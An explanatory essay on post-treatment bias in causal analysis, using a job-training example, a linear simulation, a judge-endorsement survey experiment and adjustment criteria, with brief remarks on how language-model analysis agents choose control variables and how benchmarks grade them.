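# Controlling for variables that the treatment has changed: an error in automated causal analysis and how benchmarks detect it

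## What it means to control for a variable the treatment has changed

Researchers estimating the effect of a cause usually hold other variables fixed so that they compare similar cases. If the cause has changed one of those variables, holding it fixed can move the estimate away from the true effect, and the output may look normal. This error is called post-treatment bias, and statisticians have warned about it since at least 1957. The warning now also applies to language models that carry out whole analyses, choosing which variables to hold fixed as well as writing the code. People who test these systems have to decide whether to grade that choice or only the final estimate.

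Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a job-training programme raises earnings. The programme is the *treatment*, the cause under study, and earnings over the following year are the *outcome*. The data file also contains each person's earnings in the year before the programme, and the number of months they worked and whether they belonged to a union in the year after it. The analyst could use any of these as a *control variable*, either by comparing people who share the same value of it or by adding it to a regression, which does much the same thing arithmetically. The full list of controls is the *adjustment set*. It should include earlier earnings but not months employed or union membership, each of which is left out for a different reason.

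### The effect and the confounder

Each person has two *potential outcomes*: what they would earn with the training, written Y(1), and what they would earn without it, Y(0). The difference is the programme's effect on that person. The *average treatment effect* is the mean of these differences over a stated population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which is why Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, treat the subject as a missing-data problem. The analyst has to estimate what trained people would have earned without the training, and can do so only from data on other people.

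If a lottery assigns places in the programme, the people who lost it are a suitable comparison group. If people choose for themselves, those who earned little last year are more likely to enrol, and they are also likely to earn little next year. Earlier earnings are then a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and comparing raw averages would wrongly attribute the participants' low earnings to the programme. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar problem in sales data. Among 9,212 toy cars on Amazon, price has almost no relation to sales, although economic theory predicts that raising a car's price lowers its sales. A well-known brand can both sell more and charge more, which masks the effect of price.

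### Causal graphs and the back-door criterion

A *causal graph* is a drawing in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For the training programme, assume these arrows:

- earlier earnings → programme, and earlier earnings → later earnings
- programme → later earnings (better monthly pay)
- programme → months employed → later earnings
- programme → union membership ← ambition → later earnings
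- ambition → months employed

The data has no column for ambition. Assume also that ambition does not affect who enrols, and that joining the union does not itself raise anyone's pay, because the union's agreements cover members and non-members alike.

Months employed is a *mediator*, meaning that part of the programme's effect passes through it. Union membership is a *collider*, meaning that two arrows on a path point into it. Controlling for them has opposite effects on statistical association. Association can pass along a chain of arrows or between two effects of a common cause, and controlling for the variable in the middle blocks it. A collider blocks association along its path unless we control for the collider or for something it causes.

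The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned these rules into a test for adjustment sets, the *back-door criterion*. A back-door path is a route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, so any association it carries is not an effect of the treatment. An adjustment set passes if it blocks every back-door path and contains no descendants of the treatment, which are the variables it affects directly or through other variables. Here the only back-door path runs through earlier earnings, and controlling for them blocks it. The analyst leaves out the other two candidates because they are descendants of the treatment. The analyst can then compare trained and untrained people at each level of earlier earnings and average the differences over the population, provided that every level includes both groups.

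That set is also a *minimal sufficient adjustment set*: it identifies the effect, and nothing in it can go. A graph may have several. Chernozhukov and colleagues work through one, due to Pearl, with treatment D and outcome Y. The variable X2 causes both, so it needs controlling. But X2 is also a collider on a longer path:

D ← X1 ← Z1 → X2 ← Z2 → X3 → Y

Controlling for X2 alone therefore closes the short path and opens the long one. Adding any one of X1, X3, Z1 or Z2 closes the long path again, so there are four correct two-variable sets. Grading adjustment sets, as CausalReasoningBenchmark does, requires allowing for questions with more than one correct answer.

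### Two ways to do harm

Suppose the programme raises yearly earnings by $3,000, of which $1,800 comes from extra months in work and $1,200 from better monthly pay. An analyst who compares trained and untrained people with the same number of months in work leaves the $1,800 out of the estimated effect. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) calls this mistake overadjustment bias, and its definition also covers controlling for a mediator's downstream proxies. For example, controlling for unemployment benefit, which falls as months in work rise, would remove part of the $1,800 from the estimate.

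The $3,000 is the *total effect*, and the $1,200 is a *direct effect*, the part that does not pass through a named mediator. Either is a valid *estimand*, the exact causal quantity the analyst wants to estimate, but it is a mistake to report one as the other.

Controlling for union membership biases the estimate for a different reason, since by assumption none of the effect passes through membership. Suppose 200 people have identical earlier earnings, 100 are trained and 100 are not, and half of each group is ambitious. Everyone earns a base of $20,000, ambition adds $4,000 and training adds $3,000. The course enrolls all its graduates in the union, and of the untrained people only the ambitious join. Without the union control, trained people average $25,000 and untrained people $22,000, which gives the correct difference of $3,000.

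When the analyst controls for membership, the estimate drops to $1,000. All the trained people are members, so they still average $25,000. The only untrained members are the 50 ambitious people, who average $24,000. Non-members don't contribute to the estimate, because none of them took the course. Nobody's ambition has changed, but the analyst is now comparing trained people of mixed ambition with only the ambitious half of the untrained.

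Randomisation offers no protection against this, because the selection happens after the lottery. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) contains a short derivation that applies to any post-treatment variable, and employment after a randomised training programme is one of its examples. Write M(1) for the employment status a person would have if trained, and M(0) for the status they would have if not. Trained people who have a job are the people with M(1) = 1. Untrained people who have a job are those with M(0) = 1. So an analyst who compares earnings among the employed is comparing

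E[Y(1) | M(1) = 1] with E[Y(0) | M(0) = 1],

and if the training got anyone into work, these averages belong to different sets of people. The same textbook has a grimmer case. If a treatment keeps weak patients alive, the survivors in the treated group are weaker on average than the survivors in the control group, and a comparison among survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is.

Controlling for months employed does both kinds of harm. Some of the trained people who worked ten months owe part of that work to the course, while untrained people who worked ten months did so without it and will on average be more ambitious. The estimate will therefore tend to fall below even the $1,200 direct effect. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) traces the warning that controlling for a mediator can do both kinds of harm to Pearl in 1995 and to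 Elwert and Winship in 2014. An analyst who wants a direct effect also needs to measure whatever else affects both the mediator and the outcome.

An analyst can also condition on a post-treatment variable without listing it as a control. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example of dropping unemployed people from the data before estimating the effect of education on wages. They also cite a puzzle from economic history. Nutrition improved in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, yet men's recorded heights fell. The records came from soldiers and prisoners. If taller men had better civilian prospects and stayed out of the army, the sample depended on height, and no choice of regression controls would have revealed that.

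### "Post-treatment" is not a date

A *post-treatment variable* is one that the treatment can affect, regardless of when it was recorded. Place of birth is not post-treatment, even if a survey asks for it after the course, because the course cannot have changed it. Conversely, earnings in the last month before the course are post-treatment if people cut their hours because they had been promised a place on the course. An analyst who sorts columns by date will classify many variables correctly but misclassify these two.

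In a 1957 article on covariance adjustment, a form of regression control, the statistician William Cochran judged a control variable by whether the treatment affects it, not by when it was measured. He warned, in a passage quoted in *Adjusted Means in Analysis of Covariance* (Clason and Mundfrom, 2012), that when treatments affect the controls, the adjustments "distort the nature of the treatment effect that is being measured". Hopkins (1973), in *Instructional Module on the Analysis of Covariance*, adapted the article for education researchers, explaining that if a better way of teaching reading also raises IQ, adjusting for IQ may remove much of the real effect. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, found no single rule for observational studies, because leaving the variable out can also bias the estimate.

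Rosenbaum's exception is the best argument for sometimes breaking the rule. A post-treatment variable may be the only available stand-in for something important that nobody measured beforehand. For example, pupils' test scores in their second year of high school might stand in for their scores before they arrived. In the training example, if ambition did influence who enrolled, leaving out union membership would leave ambition uncontrolled and including it would introduce the collider problem, so both estimates would be wrong. Rosenbaum advised checking how much the conclusion changes under a range of plausible assumptions about the treatment's effect on the stand-in. This takes much more work than adding a column to a regression, and an analyst has reason to do it only after recognizing that the variable is post-treatment.

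Controlling for a descendant of the treatment does not always add bias. Taking the course may teach people where the training office is, and if that knowledge has no other connection with earnings, controlling for it adds no bias, though it can make the estimate less precise. The back-door criterion excludes such variables, so it is stricter than necessary. Still, Chernozhukov and colleagues judge adjustment for post-treatment variables "almost always a bad idea" when the aim is to estimate the full effect, and that seems right as a default. A variable fixed before the treatment can also be a *bad control*, meaning a control that adds bias, if it is a collider between two unmeasured causes, one affecting the treatment and the other the outcome.

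### Why more data does not help

*Identification* means showing that the data, together with stated assumptions, determine the effect. *Estimation* means computing it from a finite sample. Choosing the adjustment set is part of identification, so better estimation cannot correct a wrong choice.

With 200,000 people instead of 200, in the same proportions, the correct comparison would still give $3,000, and the comparison that controls for union membership would still give $1,000. If earnings also vary randomly, the larger sample would make the standard error about 32 times smaller, and the second comparison's confidence interval would narrow around $1,000, the wrong number. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next, not whether the analyst is estimating the right quantity. Replacing the regression with matching or a flexible machine-learning method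 would only change how well the analyst estimates the difference between trained and untrained people with the same union status, which is still the wrong quantity.

The usual signs of a good model can favour the wrong one. Months employed predicts yearly earnings extremely well, so adding it improves the fit and may well narrow the confidence interval. The data alone also can't show whether to control for it. Ding and Li call the assumption that treatment is as good as random, given the controls, untestable in observational studies. The analyst has to draw the arrows in the causal diagram from knowledge of how the programme works.

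### When software chooses the controls

In automated causal analysis, a person gives a question, a data file and a description of each column to a language model or an agent. An agent is a program that lets the model run code and act on the results. The system chooses the study design and the adjustment set, writes and runs the analysis, and reports an estimate. It therefore handles both identification and estimation, and the person may see only the estimate. The code runs without an error message even if the adjustment set includes union membership, whereas a misspelt column name would stop it.

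Choosing controls this way is harder than solving a textbook problem about them. In an exercise from Chernozhukov and colleagues, students give a chatbot every arrow in Pearl's graph, ask it for the valid adjustment sets and look for mistakes in the reply. In automated analysis, the system typically isn't given the arrows and has to infer them from column descriptions and what it has learned about job training, unions and pay. A description such as "trade union member, 1 = yes" doesn't show whether the survey asked before or after the course, and even a date would not show whether the course influenced the answer.

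## A simulated training programme: one added control turns an effect of 1.5 into 0.5

In a simulation the analyst sets the true effect and can measure exactly how far a bad control moves the estimate, which is impossible with real data because the true effect is unknown. This simulation keeps four variables from the training example (the programme, months employed, ambition and earnings). It drops earlier earnings because a lottery now gives places to half the applicants, so nothing confounds training and earnings. The correct adjustment set is therefore empty, and the only possible mistake with controls is to add a bad one.

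### The equations

T is 1 for people who win a place and 0 for people who don't. U is ambition, which no column records. M is months employed and Y is earnings, both as differences from some baseline. Two equations generate the data:

M = aT + bU + e

Y = tT + cM + dU + v

The letters a, b, c, d and t are fixed numbers that set the size of each effect. For example, training adds a to the number of months worked, and each month worked adds c to earnings. e and v stand for luck. U, e and v are independent of one another and of the lottery, and each has a variance of 1.

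Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (t + ac)T + (d + bc)U + ce + v

The total effect is therefore t + ac, where t is the direct effect and ac is the effect through months. Because the lottery makes T independent of everything else on the right-hand side, a regression of earnings on training alone recovers t + ac.

We now add months employed to the regression. Ambition isn't in the data, so the coefficients on T and M include its effect to the extent that T and M predict ambition.

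1. Subtract training's contribution from months. What remains, M − aT, equals bU + e, a mixture of ambition and luck.
2. Predict ambition from that remainder. The best linear prediction is k(M − aT), where k is the covariance of U with bU + e divided by the variance of bU + e. That works out at k = b/(b² + 1). Knowing T as well would not improve the prediction, since the lottery had nothing to do with ambition or luck.
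3. Write U = k(M − aT) + r, where r is the part of ambition that T and M cannot predict, and put this into the earnings equation:

Y = (t − adk)T + (c + dk)M + (dr + v)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with T and M, so the other two brackets are the regression coefficients. The coefficient on training is t − adk, which differs from the total effect t + ac and, unless adk is zero, from the direct effect t.

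The minus sign is there because trained people are on average less ambitious than untrained people with the same number of months. The gap in ambition is ak, and each unit of ambition adds d to earnings.

### Where the missing 1.0 goes

When t, a, b and d are 1 and c is 0.5, k is 0.5. The total effect is 1.5 and the direct effect is 1. The regression that controls for months gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

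Half of the shortfall of 1.0 comes from the blocked path. Training adds a month of work, which adds 0.5 to the effect, and holding months employed fixed removes that 0.5. The other 0.5 is collider bias, which arises because ambition and training both affect months employed.

Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, proves a general version of this split for linear models. Once the analyst has blocked every back-door path from the treatment, the estimate equals the total effect, minus the effect that passes through the controls, plus a term that Shimokawa calls unintended bias. Here that is 0.5 = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5. The theorem shows that the last term comes from error in the control's coefficient. A month of work adds 0.5 to earnings, but its coefficient in the regression is c + dk = 1.0, because people who work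 more months are also more ambitious. The unintended bias in the training coefficient is this error of 0.5 times the one month that training adds, with the sign reversed.

With 1,000 people, the formulas give the following results, around which any one simulated sample will scatter a little.

| | Training only | Training and months |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on training | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard error | 0.118 | 0.082 |
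| 95% confidence interval | 1.27 to 1.73 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| R-squared | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Adding the control improves every statistic an analyst would normally check, but it leaves the estimate about twelve standard errors from the true effect. The unexplained variance falls from 3.5 to 1.5, and the standard error falls with it. The coefficient on months is about 36 times its standard error, so any rule that keeps "significant" controls would keep this one.

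A simulation in *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) shows a similar problem with a different kind of bad control, a category built by combining two measured covariates. Across 10,000 simulated samples of 1,000, the regression with no controls had no bias and a log-likelihood (a measure of fit, higher being better) of −3,143. Controlling for either of two combined categories introduced bias (−1.72 and 2.50) but improved the fit (−2,967 and −2,798). Unbiased control sets had the best fit, about −2,350, so a better fit doesn't indicate either more or less bias.

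The two regressions are consistent. In the longer one, training adds 0.5 directly and also adds one month, with an apparent value of 1.0, for the same total of 1.5. Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, traces the mistake to the weights used in adjustment. Adjustment compares trained and untrained people at each level of the control, then averages the results, weighting each level by how common it is in the population. When training affects the control, the levels should instead be weighted for trained people by how common each would be if everyone were trained, and for untrained people by how common each would be if no one were. Using the same weights for both groups assumes that training doesn't change months. In a randomised study, the correct weights give the difference in average earnings, which the analyst already had before adding the control.

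### Changing the numbers

The bias depends on quantities the analyst can't see, so it helps to try other values.

| Change from the first case | Total effect | Direct effect | Estimate controlling for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d = 3 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| t = c = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b = 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| d = −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

When ambition's effect on earnings is tripled, the estimated effect of the programme becomes negative. The standard error is then about 0.157, so the analyst would report a statistically significant loss from a programme that raises earnings by 1.5.

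Epidemiologists have seen this kind of reversal in real data. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) give collider bias as a plausible explanation in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. A low-weight baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

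When t and c are both zero, training has no effect on earnings, but the regression coefficient on training is still −0.5. Chernozhukov and colleagues get the same figure from a simplified model of Hollywood in which talent and friendliness are unrelated but both make people famous. Among equally famous people, each extra unit of friendliness goes with half a unit less talent.

In the last row the final number is correct, so a grader can detect the error only by looking at the controls. Suppose that U now represents a willingness to take any job, which keeps people in work and lowers their pay. With d = −1, the collider bias is +0.5, blocking the path still lowers the estimate by 0.5, and the estimate equals the true effect of 1.5. An analyst who ran both regressions as a robustness check would find that they agree. The adjustment set is still as wrong as before, and the same controls will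 give a wrong estimate on a data set where d takes another value.

In these equations the direction of the collider bias follows from the signs of a, b and d. If months becomes a yes-or-no variable, such as having a job, the signs are no longer enough to determine the direction. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) shows that it depends on how the two causes combine. Suppose 10% of people with neither training nor ambition find work, and 20% of people with just one of them. If 40% of people with both find work, training and ambition each double the chance regardless of the other. Trained and untrained workers are then equally ambitious, and comparing them produces no collider bias. If the figure is 60% and half of all applicants are ambitious, 75% of trained workers are ambitious, against 67% of untrained workers, and the comparison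 overstates the effect of the course. An analyst who has controlled for employment therefore can't assume that the estimate is too low.

### "I wanted the direct effect"

An analyst challenged for controlling for months employed could reasonably reply that they held months fixed deliberately, because the question was whether training improves monthly pay. That question concerns the *controlled direct effect*, the change in earnings that training would cause if someone also set everybody's months employed to the same value. In the simulation, this effect is 1.

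The reply is correct when b = 0, because the regression then returns exactly 1, the direct effect. In the first case the regression returns 0.5, which is wrong even for the direct effect, because the lottery randomised training but not months, and ambition is an unmeasured common cause of months and earnings. Cinelli and colleagues work through a graph in which the treatment acts only through the mediator, so the direct effect is zero, and an unmeasured variable affects both mediator and outcome. The regression still gives a nonzero estimate of the direct effect. With t = 0 and the other numbers as in the first case, the estimate would be −0.5, which an analyst might well explain as training pushing people into badly paid jobs.

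More data cannot settle whether the condition holds. In a second hypothetical world, ambition plays no part, training adds 0.5 to earnings directly, and each month of work adds 1.0. Luck has a variance of 2 in the months equation and 1.5 in the earnings equation. If ambition and luck are normally distributed, training, months and earnings have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. The direct effect is 1 in the first world and 0.5 in the second, but no test on those three variables can distinguish the two. The total effect is 1.5 in both. I think this is the best reason to treat the total effect as the default in a randomised study. The lottery alone justifies it, whereas the direct effect also needs an assumption about ambition that somebody has to defend.

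Even a correctly estimated direct effect may not be what the user wants to know. Pearl gives the example of a world where education raises salary only by raising skill. Among people who end up with the same skill, education makes no difference to salary. But people who have that skill now would earn more with more schooling, because their skill would have risen too. Pearl argues that people usually want the second comparison. Likewise, a user who asks how the programme changed earnings is asking for its total effect.

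### Post-treatment variables that do no harm

Cinelli and colleagues sort eighteen small graphs by how adding one more control changes the estimated total effect. Six of the controls are good, meaning that they reduce bias, and seven are bad. The other five are neutral, meaning that they don't affect bias but may change the precision. Two of the bad controls precede the treatment. In the seven graphs where the treatment affects the control, five controls are bad and two are neutral.

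The simulation can quantify these differences. Each variable below, apart from months, is a score equal to the sum of its causes plus fresh noise with a variance of 1 (for unemployment benefit, months are subtracted). The other values are the same as in the first case, and each regression adds one control.

| Control added | What affects it | Coefficient on training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
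| None | | 1.5 | 0.118 |
| Knowing where the training office is | Training | 1.5 | 0.132 |
| Union involvement | Training and ambition | 0.75 | 0.103 |
| Unemployment benefit | Months employed | 0.83 | 0.097 |
| Months employed | Training and ambition | 0.5 | 0.082 |
| Savings at the end of the year | Earnings | 0.33 | 0.059 |

The harmless control is the only one that increases the standard error. It overlaps with training and explains nothing about earnings, so it leaves less independent variation in training. Each harmful control reduces the standard error, and savings, which distort the estimate most, reduce it most. An analyst choosing controls by standard error would therefore have picked savings, though other numbers could give a different pattern.

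Controlling for savings is legitimate only for testing whether training had any effect, not for estimating the effect's size. Cinelli and colleagues point out that controlling for an effect of the outcome shrinks or distorts the estimate of a real effect but does not create an effect where none exists. If training did nothing, its coefficient would still be zero.

Cinelli and colleagues classify controls like unemployment benefit as overcontrol, because holding benefit fixed partly holds months fixed. Shimokawa finds the label somewhat misleading for linear models. Benefit carries none of training's effect to earnings, so in Shimokawa's accounting the blocked-path term is zero and the whole loss of 0.67 is unintended bias, of the same kind that a collider produces. Benefit is a bad control under either classification, but the distinction is useful because an analyst checking whether a variable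 "lies on the path" from training to earnings would find that benefit does not, and might control for it.

A post-treatment control can even remove bias. Suppose the earnings survey reaches only people who visit the training office. Trained people visit more because they know where it is, and ambitious people visit more because they are looking for work. The comparison is then biased because being in the sample depends on both training and ambition. Controlling for knowledge of the office's location removes the link between training and being in the sample. Cinelli and colleagues show that in a linear model this recovers the full effect.

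### A complete rule

The back-door criterion would reject knowledge of the office's location along with savings and months employed. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, replace it with a more exact test, the *adjustment criterion*. For a single treatment, a set of controls passes if it meets two conditions:

- It contains no variable that lies on a causal path from the treatment to the outcome, and no descendant of such a variable. The treatment itself doesn't count as lying on the path, but the outcome does.
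- It blocks every non-causal path between treatment and outcome.

Knowledge of the office's location meets both conditions. Union involvement meets the first but fails the second, because controlling for it opens the path from training through union involvement and ambition to earnings. Benefit and savings fail the first condition because they are descendants of months employed and earnings. Months employed fails both conditions, and each failure lowers the estimate by 0.5.

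If a set of controls passes the criterion, adjusting for it gives the right effect whatever the sizes of the effects in the graph. The criterion is also *complete*, which means that if a set fails, adjusting for it gives the wrong answer in at least one model with the same arrows. The criterion therefore rejects months employed even when d = −1 and the errors happen to cancel, because they don't cancel in every model with those arrows.

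Shpitser and colleagues describe a case where the complete criterion is more useful in practice than the back-door criterion. Researchers want to estimate a drug's effect on an outcome soon afterwards. They know which patients drank heavily over a long period, but not whether the drinking began before the drug. If the drinking came first, it affects both how patients react to the drug and the outcome, so the researchers must adjust for it. If it came later, the drug may have influenced it, but the drinking had no time to damage the liver and affect the outcome. The back-door criterion forbids adjustment in the second case, but the complete criterion allows it in both, so the researchers can adjust for drinking without knowing which came first.

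*Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (Perković, Textor and colleagues, 2016) extends the criterion to graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. Its term for the variables excluded by the first condition is the *forbidden set*. The paper also shows how to construct an adjustment set when the data include every variable in the graph. The set contains every direct or indirect cause of the treatment or the outcome, except the treatment, the outcome and anything in the forbidden set. If any valid adjustment set exists, this one is valid. The free program dagitty carries out this search once someone has drawn the graph.

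If the survey had measured ambition, the recipe would have selected it as a control and left out months. That regression estimates the effect at 1.5 with a standard error of 0.071, smaller than the 0.082 for the wrong estimate.

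## The judge endorsement experiment: how a post-treatment control undoes randomisation

Outside a simulation, the best substitute for a known true effect is a randomised experiment. The plain difference between the two groups is an unbiased estimate of the effect, so an analyst can see how far an added control moves the result. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) ran a survey experiment in April 2017 to show this, and they report it in *How Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*.

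The experiment had 1,234 respondents, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents first answered questions about themselves, including where they stood on a seven-point scale from very liberal (1) to very conservative (7). They then saw a photograph and short biography of Allison Eid, a justice on the Colorado Supreme Court. In the treatment group, the biography had one extra line: Donald Trump had named Eid as one of 11 judges he might pick for the US Supreme Court. Respondents then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep Eid on the Colorado court. After giving this rating, they placed Eid on the liberal–conservative scale.

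In total, 1,182 people answered the question about keeping Eid. Support averaged 2.381 in the control group and was 0.214 lower in the treatment group. The lower support is unsurprising, since 59% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

Suppose a reviewer suspects that the endorsement worked by making Eid look more conservative, and not through people's feelings about Trump. The author could control for each respondent's *ideological distance* from Eid, the gap between their own position and the position they gave her, or split the sample by it, and Montgomery and colleagues did both.

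| Analysis | Respondents | Effect of the endorsement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,182 | −0.214 | −0.301 to −0.127 |
| Controlling for distance | 1,178 | −0.057 | −0.138 to 0.024 |
| Only people within one point of Eid | 504 | +0.257 | 0.132 to 0.382 |
| Only people further from Eid | 674 | −0.460 | −0.567 to −0.353 |

Adding the control removes nearly three-quarters of the effect, and the rest is not statistically significant. An author could easily report this as evidence that perceived ideology explains the endorsement effect. As in the simulation, the standard error does not reveal the problem, since it falls slightly, from 0.044 to 0.041. The split suggests instead that the endorsement helps Eid among people who feel close to her and hurts her twice as much as average among everyone else.

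### Who counts as close to the judge

The endorsement moved Eid's average placement from 3.821, about the middle of the scale, to 4.781, close to "slightly conservative". This also changed who counted as close to her. Suppose two people would each place Eid at 4 without the endorsement and at 5 with it. The slightly liberal one, at 3, is within one point of her only if untreated, while the somewhat conservative one, at 6, is within one point only if treated. So among people who feel close to Eid, the treatment group has more conservatives and fewer liberals than the control group.

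In the close group, treated respondents' own ideology averaged 4.633, against 3.652 for controls. Respondents had reported their ideology before they saw the biography, so the endorsement cannot have changed those answers, and the gap of almost a full point comes entirely from who ended up in the group. The estimate of +0.257 therefore compares treated people who lean conservative with untreated people who lean liberal, and conservatives would probably view a judge on Trump's list more favourably.

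The published averages also show roughly how many people changed groups. They imply that about half of the controls felt close to Eid, but only about 37% of treated respondents did. Weighted by size, the two subgroup estimates average −0.153, whereas the overall estimate is −0.214. If the endorsement had not moved anyone between groups, the two figures would differ only by chance. But some of its effect came from moving people out of the close group, where support was higher, and neither subgroup estimate includes that part.

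The author could also control for respondents' own ideology, which would correct this imbalance. But other traits, such as trust in courts or attention to the news, may also affect both where people place Eid and whether they would keep her. Montgomery and colleagues stress that conditioning on a post-treatment variable can unbalance the groups on all such traits, including those nobody measured. An analyst who wants to know whether liberals and conservatives react differently should split the sample by respondents' own ideology.

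### Dropping rows is the same mistake

The subgroup estimates use no control variables. To get +0.257, an analyst deletes the 674 more distant respondents and regresses support on the endorsement alone. An empty adjustment set is correct for a randomised experiment, so a grader who reads only the list of controls would find nothing wrong.

Montgomery and colleagues show algebraically that, in a simple model, the bias from controlling for a yes-or-no variable is a weighted average of the bias from keeping only the "yes" cases and the bias from keeping only the "no" cases.

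In the earlier example of education and wages, an analyst who keeps only people with jobs conditions on a result of education. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 would work either way, earning $22 an hour with a degree and $20 without. Another 20 would find work only with a degree, at $14 an hour, and the last 20 would not work in either case. If all 100 had degrees, the 80 workers would average $20. If none did, the 60 workers would also average $20. Even if a lottery handed out the degrees, a comparison of employed people would show no effect, although the degree gives 60 people a raise and 20 people a job.

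The analyst may drop people without writing any code to do so. The wage column is blank for people without jobs, and most regression software skips rows with blanks. In other cases the selection happens before the analyst receives the file. *Post-treatment problems* (Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre, 2026) discusses police records, which cover only the drivers whom officers stopped. If a driver's perceived race affects whether an officer stops the car, comparing rates of police violence by race among recorded stops conditions on a post-treatment variable.

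Experimenters often drop people who fail a *manipulation check*, a question about whether they noticed the treatment. Montgomery and colleagues tried this on data from Broockman and Butler, who had worked with state legislators to vary the letters sent to constituents and had correctly kept everyone in the analysis. Among constituents who disagreed with the legislator's policy, sending a letter explaining it raised approval of the legislator by 13.5 percentage points. Only 55% of people who were sent the letter recalled getting one, and so did 17% of people who weren't. When Montgomery and colleagues dropped the treated people who didn't recall a letter, the estimate rose to 23.2 points. But the people who remembered the letter had already liked the legislator more, so dropping the others raised average prior approval in the treatment group from 0.28 to 0.56, compared with 0.17 in the control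 group. The estimates are noisy, and Montgomery and colleagues note that the differences between them are not necessarily significant, so the imbalance in prior approval is clearer evidence that dropping people biased the comparison.

The original comparison, between everyone who was sent a letter and everyone who was not, gives the *intention-to-treat effect*. It remains valid however many people threw the letter away, but it measures the effect of sending a letter, and the researcher may care about the effect of reading one.

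Researchers sometimes defend an exclusion by testing whether the treatment changed the number of people excluded. This test can't show that the exclusion is harmless. It may miss a small effect, and the treatments may lose equal numbers of different kinds of people, such as bored participants in one and suspicious participants in another. Montgomery and colleagues found a possible case in a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, in which some players acted as enforcers and could penalise others for not contributing to a common pot. The original analysis excluded groups where the enforcer had targeted someone who did contribute. The treatments had no statistically significant effect on such targeting, but the exclusion shrank one of the main effects, from paying enforcers out of the penalties when players could see everything, from −1.055 to −0.657. Chance may account for part of this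 change, because the exclusion also removed about a third of the observations.

### How often experts do it

Montgomery and colleagues checked all 75 articles reporting experiments that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, or 46.7%, the analysis conditioned on a variable that the treatment could plausibly have affected:

- 16 controlled for such a variable, or interacted it with the treatment
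- 11 dropped or selected cases
- 8 did both

Nine of the 35 articles conditioned on a variable that their own analyses showed the treatment had affected.

The 46.7% includes studies that lost participants after treatment through no choice of the researchers, and one that dropped only seven of 248 participants, where Montgomery and colleagues expect little bias. It is therefore not the share of articles with wrong conclusions. Even so, these were randomised experiments, where the treatment and its timing are usually obvious.

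The same mistake is common in audit experiments, where researchers send identical requests under different names to test for discrimination. An analysis of the replies' tone leaves out everyone who didn't reply, and the name may affect who replies. Coppock's *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (2018) reports that 7 of 20 audits of legislators and 9 of 29 audits of employers wrongly conditioned on getting a response.

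The error seems to be more common in observational research. The course notes *Pervasive problem* quote a count of empirical papers in the top three political science journals from 2010 to 2015, taken from a 2015 version of Acharya, Blackwell and Sen's *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (2016). Of these papers, 40% explicitly conditioned on a post-treatment variable, 27% conditioned on one that could plausibly be post-treatment, and 33% did neither. Montgomery and colleagues cite the same work for a higher figure, as many as four in five observational studies. Two-thirds is the safer figure because it matches the sum of the first two groups in the quoted count.

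Researchers mostly have respectable reasons for controlling for post-treatment variables. Those who do observational work learn to worry about omitted variables, and some carry the habit into experiments, where randomisation has already dealt with that problem. Others want more precise estimates, or are answering a reviewer who asked them to rule out another explanation. Given the counts, publication in a top journal is not enough to make a study's adjustment set a reliable reference answer for a benchmark.

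### Asking first, and what asking does

The simplest remedy is to record controls, attention checks and *moderators* (traits by which the effect may vary) before the treatment. The main drawback is *priming*, which means that a question can change how people react to what comes next. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines this trade-off using a survey experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley, where land has long been a source of conflict. Participants heard a campaign speech that either mentioned land or didn't, and the researchers wanted to know whether the land appeal worked better on people who felt insecure about their own land rights. Asking about land rights before the speech gets everyone thinking about land, so the appeal may make less difference, but if interviewers ask afterwards, the speech may change the answers.

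Horowitz and Klaus, who ran the experiment, randomised whether people got the land questions before or after the appeal. In the conditions that Blackwell and colleagues analyse, 188 people got the questions before and 187 got them after. In both groups, the appeal seemed to work better on insecure people, by 25 to 50 percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant only when the groups were combined.

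Blackwell and colleagues then work out what each design can establish without further assumptions. When interviewers ask first, the effect on unprimed people in either group could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points, the same range an analyst would have with no data. The range is this wide because the question could, in principle, have reversed everyone's answer. The analyst can narrow it by assuming, for example, that priming moves support for the candidate in only one direction, but the data still don't determine a single value.

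Priming may be a smaller problem in practice than those bounds suggest. Blackwell and colleagues cite two recent comparisons. Albertson and Jessee found that moving the moderator question made little difference in a question-wording experiment, and Sheagley and Clifford got similar results whether they asked the moderator question just before treatment or in an earlier survey. Both comparisons cover only particular experiments, and Sheagley and Clifford warn against generalising.

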